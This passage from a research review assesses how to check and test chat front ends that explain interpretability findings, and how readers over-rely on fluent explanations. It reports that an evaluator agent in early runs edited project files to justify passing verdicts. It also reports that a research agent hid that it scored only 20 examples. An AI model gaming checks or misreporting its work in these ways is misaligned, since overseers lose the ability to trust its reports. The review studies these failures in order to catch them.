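1. The terms must add up, each cited variable must appear in the text with its value and contribution, and every number in the text must come from the sum.
2. The cited variables must be ones that really influence the result.
3. The recommended decision must be the right one.
4. The model should not recommend the intervention to people it would harm.

Only the first layer is a check against the record. The others require knowing the truth, so Pan and colleagues ran a simulation in which they set the true effects. They trained the model once on explanations of the true effects and once on explanations of effects estimated from data by a standard statistical method. Where the table has a range, its two figures come from two versions of the simulation.

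| Result | Trained on true effects | Trained on estimated effects |
|---|---|---|
| Texts in which every number matched the sum | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Correlation with the true effects | 0.91–0.93 | 0.72–0.73 |
| Cited variables that did not change the effect | 0% | 26% |
| People the intervention would harm who got a recommendation for it | 3–29% | 37–100% |

The same share of texts passed the number check in both columns, although the explanations in the second column were far worse. In the version with the worst result, only about 3% of people were better off without the intervention, and the trained model recommended it to all of them.

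Pan and colleagues also applied the method to American school data, to estimate whether advanced mathematics courses make students more likely to go to college. For 1,834 test students, 98.8% of the explanations passed the audit, and the rest had minor errors, such as a wrong word for the direction of a small contribution. Yet the model recommended the courses to all 1,834 students, including 34 for whom the original method had estimated they would not help.

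The number check tests whether an answer is faithful to the record, and the other three layers come closer to testing whether it is faithful to the subject model. Researchers usually don't know the true role of a neuron or feature, but they do know the role of each component in the small purpose-built circuits in HyVE's benchmark, so a designer could run the second layer on those.

### Running the code again

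Reading the record is not enough to check it. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an agent that evaluates interpretability projects by running their code. Its checklist covers whether the conclusions match the results, whether another run gives the same results, and whether the findings hold for new models or data.

They tested it on 30 projects. AI agents produced 20 of them, half by repeating published studies and half by exploring open questions. The other ten were code collections from human researchers. Experts filled in the same checklist for comparison.

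MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the verdicts. Agreement fell to about 45% on average for versions that could read only the final report or could read the code but not run it. These versions gave too many projects failing verdicts.

Running the code exposed problems that a reader of the report could not have found. In a project on how a model completes acronyms, the research agent reported a score of 0.66, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72 when it ran the code. The scores differed because the research agent had used only the first 20 examples without reporting this, which the expert had not noticed. In a project on the circuit for "Mary" and "John", the report stated that the results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, but the circuit had kept −4.2% of the original performance. A front end that stored this conclusion without the number would repeat it to every user.

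MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that experts had identified, and 51 that they had not. These counts are more informative than the agreement rate. If each problem is one failed checklist item, the agent disagreed with the experts on 71 items (the 20 problems it missed and the 51 that only it found), which is only slightly better than the 87 disagreements of an evaluator that passed every item.

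Some of the 51 extra problems are probably real, though, since the experts had limited time and gave the agent's assessments more than 4.7 out of 5 on average. The three experts also co-wrote the study, and each project had only one reviewer. Some disagreements were about definitions, such as whether copied blocks of code count as redundant.

One of the 20 problems that only experts found was a figure of +0.13 that the report presented as a neuron's overall support value, although it came from a single translation task. The evaluator also tended to give a pass when the checklist was ambiguous. In some early runs it changed the project's files to justify a pass, so Bai and colleagues restricted its access to them.

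A full evaluation took MechEvalAgent half an hour to an hour, compared with 2.2 hours for an expert. MechEvalAgent is therefore too slow to run on every user question, but it is reasonable to run it on a new batch of records before they enter the store.

### What a pass rate hides

ELIA's figure of 94.2% is the share of claims that its checker approved. The share that is true may differ, depending on how many errors the checker misses.

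Suppose a front-end model makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong. The checker catches 80% of the wrong claims and wrongly flags 2% of the correct ones. It catches 40 errors, misses 10, and flags 0.02 × 950 = 19 correct claims. It approves the remaining 941 claims, of which 10, or about 1.1%, are wrong.

If errors are independent, the chance that an answer made up of ten approved claims contains at least one error is

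1 − (1 − 10/941)^10 ≈ 0.10

So about one such answer in ten has an error. Without the checker, about four in ten would (1 − 0.95^10), so the check is well worth having.

However, a much weaker checker could produce the same pass rate:

| Quantity (invented) | Better case | Worse case |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims among 1,000 | 50 | 100 |
| Share of wrong claims caught | 80% | 50% |
| Share of correct claims flagged | 2% | 1% |
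| Claims approved | 941 | 941 |
| Approved claims that are wrong | 10 (1.1%) | 50 (5.3%) |
| Ten-claim answers with an error | About 10% | About 42% |

Both checkers approve 94.1% of the claims, almost exactly ELIA's figure, so the pass rate alone doesn't show whether a system is good or poor. A designer also needs to know what share of errors the checker catches, and can measure this by planting errors in correct answers, ideally one per answer. Some of the planted errors should be plausible, since a checker that catches a changed number may still miss an unsupported reason.

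Errors are unlikely to be independent. They cluster in records that look surprising, and a judge may also have difficulty with those records. If the errors the judge misses are concentrated in a few answers, fewer than one answer in ten will contain an error, but those that do may contain several. Most of these answers will go to users who asked about surprising components.

### What the answer leaves out

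All of these checks on wording begin with the claims in the answer. If the answer leaves something out, there is no claim to extract and nothing to compare. Consider this answer about feature 4071:

"Feature 4071 has the label 'days of the week', with a score of 0.81. Removing it lowered the probability of 'morning' from 0.42 to 0.37."

Every claim matches the record, so the answer would score 100%. But it omits that the removal test covered only one prompt and that "deadline" is among the top tokens, so a reader could easily conclude that the label is right and the effect is general. *The Warrant Gap* has a category for statements like these, which are no longer supported once the reader knows the missing context, but its method does not solve the problem.

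A repair loop could encourage omissions, because deleting a doubtful sentence is an easy way to pass the check. Rerunning the code also does not help if the new result matches the record but the answer still omits the conditions of the test.

Omissions can also be uneven. In the law school data of Van den Bulck and colleagues, explanations mentioned an applicant's college grades 45% of the time when they were above the average for accepted applicants and 25% of the time when they were below it. For 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also added a sentence stating, correctly, that race and gender had played no part in the decision. This sentence took up space within the 250-word limit, and explanations that contained it covered 10.7% of the less important variables, compared with 23.6% for explanations without it. An accuracy score would not detect any of these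 differences.

To catch omissions, a program has to start from the record and look for each required item in the answer. Van den Bulck and colleagues did this for the three most important variables and found that Claude mentioned 99.9% of them and Ministral 14B 94.3%. Pan and colleagues' first layer also requires every cited variable to appear in the text, but it doesn't cover variables the explanation never cites. MechEvalAgent could compare one research project's code with a paper describing its experiments, so it detected that the code for two of them was missing.

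Each of these checks depends on a list of what the answer should include, which somebody must write in advance, as they would for a template. For feature 4071, the list could contain the three top tokens and the number of prompts in the removal test. If the model left any of these out, the program could add a fixed sentence to the end of the answer.

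## Whether readers understand more or only trust more

Even a complete and correct answer is useful only if it helps readers understand the subject model. A conversation could help, because readers can ask about whatever confuses them. But it could also make weak findings sound convincing, so that readers trust the answers more without understanding the model any better.

Most user studies have measured whether people can find information in a system and how much they like using it. Fewer have tested whether people can then predict what a model will do or notice that an explanation is wrong, though these abilities are better signs of understanding.

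### ELIA's study of 18 students

ELIA's is the only study in this section about the internal components of a language model. Eighteen computer science undergraduates, most with little or moderate experience of language models, spent about an hour with the system. They used all three analysis pages and answered three multiple-choice questions about each.

In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, novices scored 0.95 out of 1 on average, intermediate users 0.98 and experts 1.00. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which was not significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the written explanations helped non-experts close the gap with experts.

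The study can't show this, because with only 18 people, a measured correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.7. Experience may therefore matter a lot. The questions were also too easy. Novices missed less than half a question each on average, which left experts almost no room to do better.

The biggest problem is that every student saw the written explanations, with no comparison group that saw only the charts. We therefore can't tell whether the right answers came from the explanations, the charts or what the students already knew. The person running the session may also have helped, since students often asked for context.

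The students clearly preferred interactive views. They praised a 3D map of the function vectors and a tool for exploring parts of a circuit, but found the attribution heatmap confusing. All three pages had written explanations, so this preference is mainly about the charts.

### TalkToModel and InterroLang

The strongest result in favour of conversation comes from TalkToModel, which explains models that make predictions from tabular data. Slack and colleagues compared it with a dashboard of charts and controls that had similar functions. Forty-five health workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning answered five questions with each system, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient's prediction.

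| Result | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered, health workers | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Answers correct, health workers | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Questions answered, machine learning group | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Answers correct, machine learning group | 62.5% | 100% |
| Median time per question | 159 seconds | 76 seconds |

Almost half of the mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important input variables for one person, and looking up those answers took several steps. The conversation seems to have helped mainly because people didn't have to search for the right chart. Nobody had to predict the model's behaviour or spot an error. TalkToModel's answers also came from templates, so the result doesn't support letting a language model write its own answers.

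Feldhus and colleagues used InterroLang to test whether people could predict a classifier's labels. Participants read a text and asked for explanations one at a time until they were ready to guess how the classifier had labelled it. They were right 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the type of explanation.

These figures are weak evidence, because only six people took part, four of whom had written the study, and nobody guessed without seeing explanations. The classifiers were right roughly 70% to 80% of the time, so a person who ignored the explanations and labelled each text correctly would have matched the classifiers about that often. The 95% figure was for free-text reasons written by a language model whose prompt included the classifier's label, so a reason for calling a tweet offensive more or less gives the label away.

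Barbu and colleagues compared their heart disease assistant with a dashboard that offered the same explanation methods. They recruited ten people but could use the results of only five. Four of the five correctly named the most important variable for a particular patient when using the assistant. When using the dashboard, all five instead named the most important variable across all patients.

When asked to describe the model that made the predictions, one participant described the language model that ran the chat. This mistake would be even easier if the subject model were also a language model, so a front end should name the subject model in its answers.

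### Conversation and over-reliance

The largest controlled experiment on this question found that a more fluent conversation made people easier to mislead. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the experiment, in which 306 people judged ten loan applications. They first decided alone, then could change their answer after seeing advice from a prediction model that was right 70% of the time.

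One group saw only the advice. The other four could also look at explanations, through a dashboard, a chat with buttons, a similar chat that referred back to the person's own reasons, or a chat in which GPT-4 answered typed questions.

| Group | Kept a right answer when the advice was wrong | Switched to right advice | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 57% | 35% | 62% | 22 min |
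| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% | 34 min |
| Chat with buttons | 23% | 60% | 67% | 52 min |
| Chat about own reasons | 26% | 52% | 64% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chat | 11% | 48% | 63% | 62 min |

Every kind of explanation made people more likely to abandon a right answer. The GPT-4 group did so significantly more often than the dashboard group, though He and colleagues report no significant difference between GPT-4 and the chats with buttons. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

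The study measured understanding by comparing the three variables each person considered most important with the model's SHAP ranking. The GPT-4 group's choices matched the ranking significantly less well than those of the other three groups that received explanations. According to the paper's abstract, conversation led to better understanding than the dashboard, but the statistical test did not support this.

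The GPT-4 group reported no more trust than the other groups with explanations, and its average trust ratings were slightly lower. A survey about trust would not have revealed the problem. He et al. suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people who have seen an explanation think they understand more than they do.

Written explanations can increase reliance on a model's predictions even without a conversation. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict outcomes such as whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and most also saw its explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but were no more accurate. Much of the extra reliance seems to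 have been on wrong predictions.

There is also evidence that prose can improve understanding. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues in which people understood a prediction model much better from written narratives than from raw SHAP output. The comparison favours prose because few people can read raw SHAP output, but interpretability records are similarly hard to read.

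Explanations may raise confidence partly just by adding text. In *Quality Without Usefulness* by Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), explanations of energy forecasts raised readers' confidence but did not improve their accuracy on any of five tasks. A control with placebo text indicated that the extra confidence came from having any text at all. The readers were language models, so this is weak evidence about people, but placebo text would be a useful control in future studies.

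Only one of these experiments compared a conversation directly with fixed prose. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave 42 people the same charts about a model that predicted bike rentals. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it made noticeable errors. One group could also question a chat assistant, and the other had a page of written questions and answers. Both groups took the final test without the assistant or the page.

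The chat group answered 50% of the questions about the model's behaviour correctly, compared with 47% for the other group. On questions about where the model went wrong, the scores were 34% and 31%. Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a larger sample to change the result much. But their figures don't rule out that the chat lowered understanding of the model by up to about 10 percentage points, or raised it by up to 15. Participants also made only modest use of the help they had.

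### What an interface can do to help readers check

*Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) argues that studies rarely show convincingly that written narratives help people detect AI errors better than raw explanations do. It proposes that language models act as devil's advocates, questioning an explanation instead of just translating it. An experiment by He and colleagues tested a chat with a similar aim, which focused on people's own reasons, and found no significant improvement over the ordinary chat with buttons.

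Making errors easier to see has worked better. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students each checked ten worked solutions to school maths problems. Nine of the solutions contained a planted error.

One group read plain text. The other three saw the problem and its key values beside the solution, with each value in the same colour wherever it appeared. They could also step through the solution as text, code or a graph.

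| Layout | Judged correctly | Wrong step found |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90% in the first column, so those results are less impressive than they look. The second column is better evidence, because the wrong step is hard to find by guessing. The experiment tested the aids together, so it can't show which of them helped. Readers can also find a maths error by working through the problem, but they can check an answer about feature 4071 only against the record.

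The table adds results from earlier in the report and one that Marusich and colleagues cite.

| Aid | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Link each value to its field | SymGen, 60 people | About 20% faster checking, but no more errors found |
| Show source values beside the text | Zhou and colleagues, together with other aids | More errors found |
| Mark statements as verified or contradicted | ELIA shows such marks | Effect on readers unknown |
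| Explain what an explanation can't show | Xuan and colleagues | People recognised unsupported conclusions more often |
| Keep a general warning on screen | Bo and colleagues (2025) | People relied on answers more appropriately |

Showing values beside the prose is the easiest of these to justify for interpretability records. For example, the interface could show "1 prompt: 0.42 → 0.37" next to the claim that removing feature 4071 makes "morning" less likely. A reader would then see, without clicking a link, that the effect is small and that the evidence comes from only one prompt.

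Marks on statements are riskier. ELIA's checker verified the unfounded claim that high activation suggests confidence, and a reader who sees a "verified" mark has less reason to question it. It may be safer to mark only statements that the record doesn't support, with a note such as "The record contains no test of this". Readers could still take a missing note as approval, so this design also needs testing.

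### An experiment that would settle the question

None of the experiments on conversation planted errors in the explanations themselves. He and colleagues used wrong advice, and Kruschel and colleagues used a flawed model. To find out whether conversation makes weak interpretability findings persuasive, researchers would need to plant errors in some records, show people the same records with and without a conversation, and count how many errors people notice.

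Four groups would separate the effect of conversation from that of prose:

- the record alone, with fixed definitions of its fields
- the record and a fixed written explanation
- the record and a chat that answers from templates
- the record and a chat in which the front-end model writes its own answers

Each person might see 20 records, five of them altered, without knowing how many were altered. This error rate is closer to ordinary use than nine in ten, which would teach people to expect mistakes. The unaltered records should come from components whose roles are known, such as those in HyVE's small purpose-built circuits.

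Every altered record has to contain the evidence that exposes the error. For example, its label could be "months of the year" while its example texts are full of weekdays, or its summary could describe a rise where the stored probabilities fall. The changes should also resemble real mistakes. Some could put the top three components in the wrong order, which was the most common kind of rank error Van den Bulck and colleagues found.

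The front-end model would answer from the altered record. If it detected the mismatch and reported it to the reader, that would count as a benefit of conversation.

Counting the errors people notice is not enough, because someone who distrusts everything will notice them all. A standard measure from psychology corrects for this:

d′ = z(share of altered records flagged) − z(share of unaltered records flagged)

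Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means people are better at telling altered records from unaltered ones, no matter how suspicious they are overall. The table shows how the score would distinguish three possible effects of a chat.

| Result (invented) | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
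| Record alone | 60% | 15% | 1.29 |
| Chat makes readers more trusting | 45% | 8% | 1.28 |
| Chat makes readers worse at judging | 45% | 15% | 0.91 |
| Chat makes readers better at judging | 75% | 15% | 1.71 |

Readers miss the same number of errors in the second and third rows. But in the second row they also raise fewer false alarms, which means they are less suspicious but can still tell good records from bad ones as well as before. A warning on the screen might be enough to correct that. In the third row, the chat has made readers worse at telling good records from bad ones, and the designer would have to change the chat's answers.

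Afterwards, the researchers should close the chat and test whether participants can predict the subject model's behaviour. They could show participants new texts and ask whether a component will be active on each, then run the subject model to get the correct answers. They should also ask how confident participants are in each prediction, because high confidence in wrong predictions would be a sign of trust without understanding.

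If the share of altered records that people flag has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, each of the four groups would need about 140 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. The total, about 560 people, is nearly twice as many as in He and colleagues' experiment. The researchers should also record how long each person takes, because extra time alone could change how many errors people notice. In He and colleagues' experiment, the GPT-4 group spent almost twice as long as the dashboard group.
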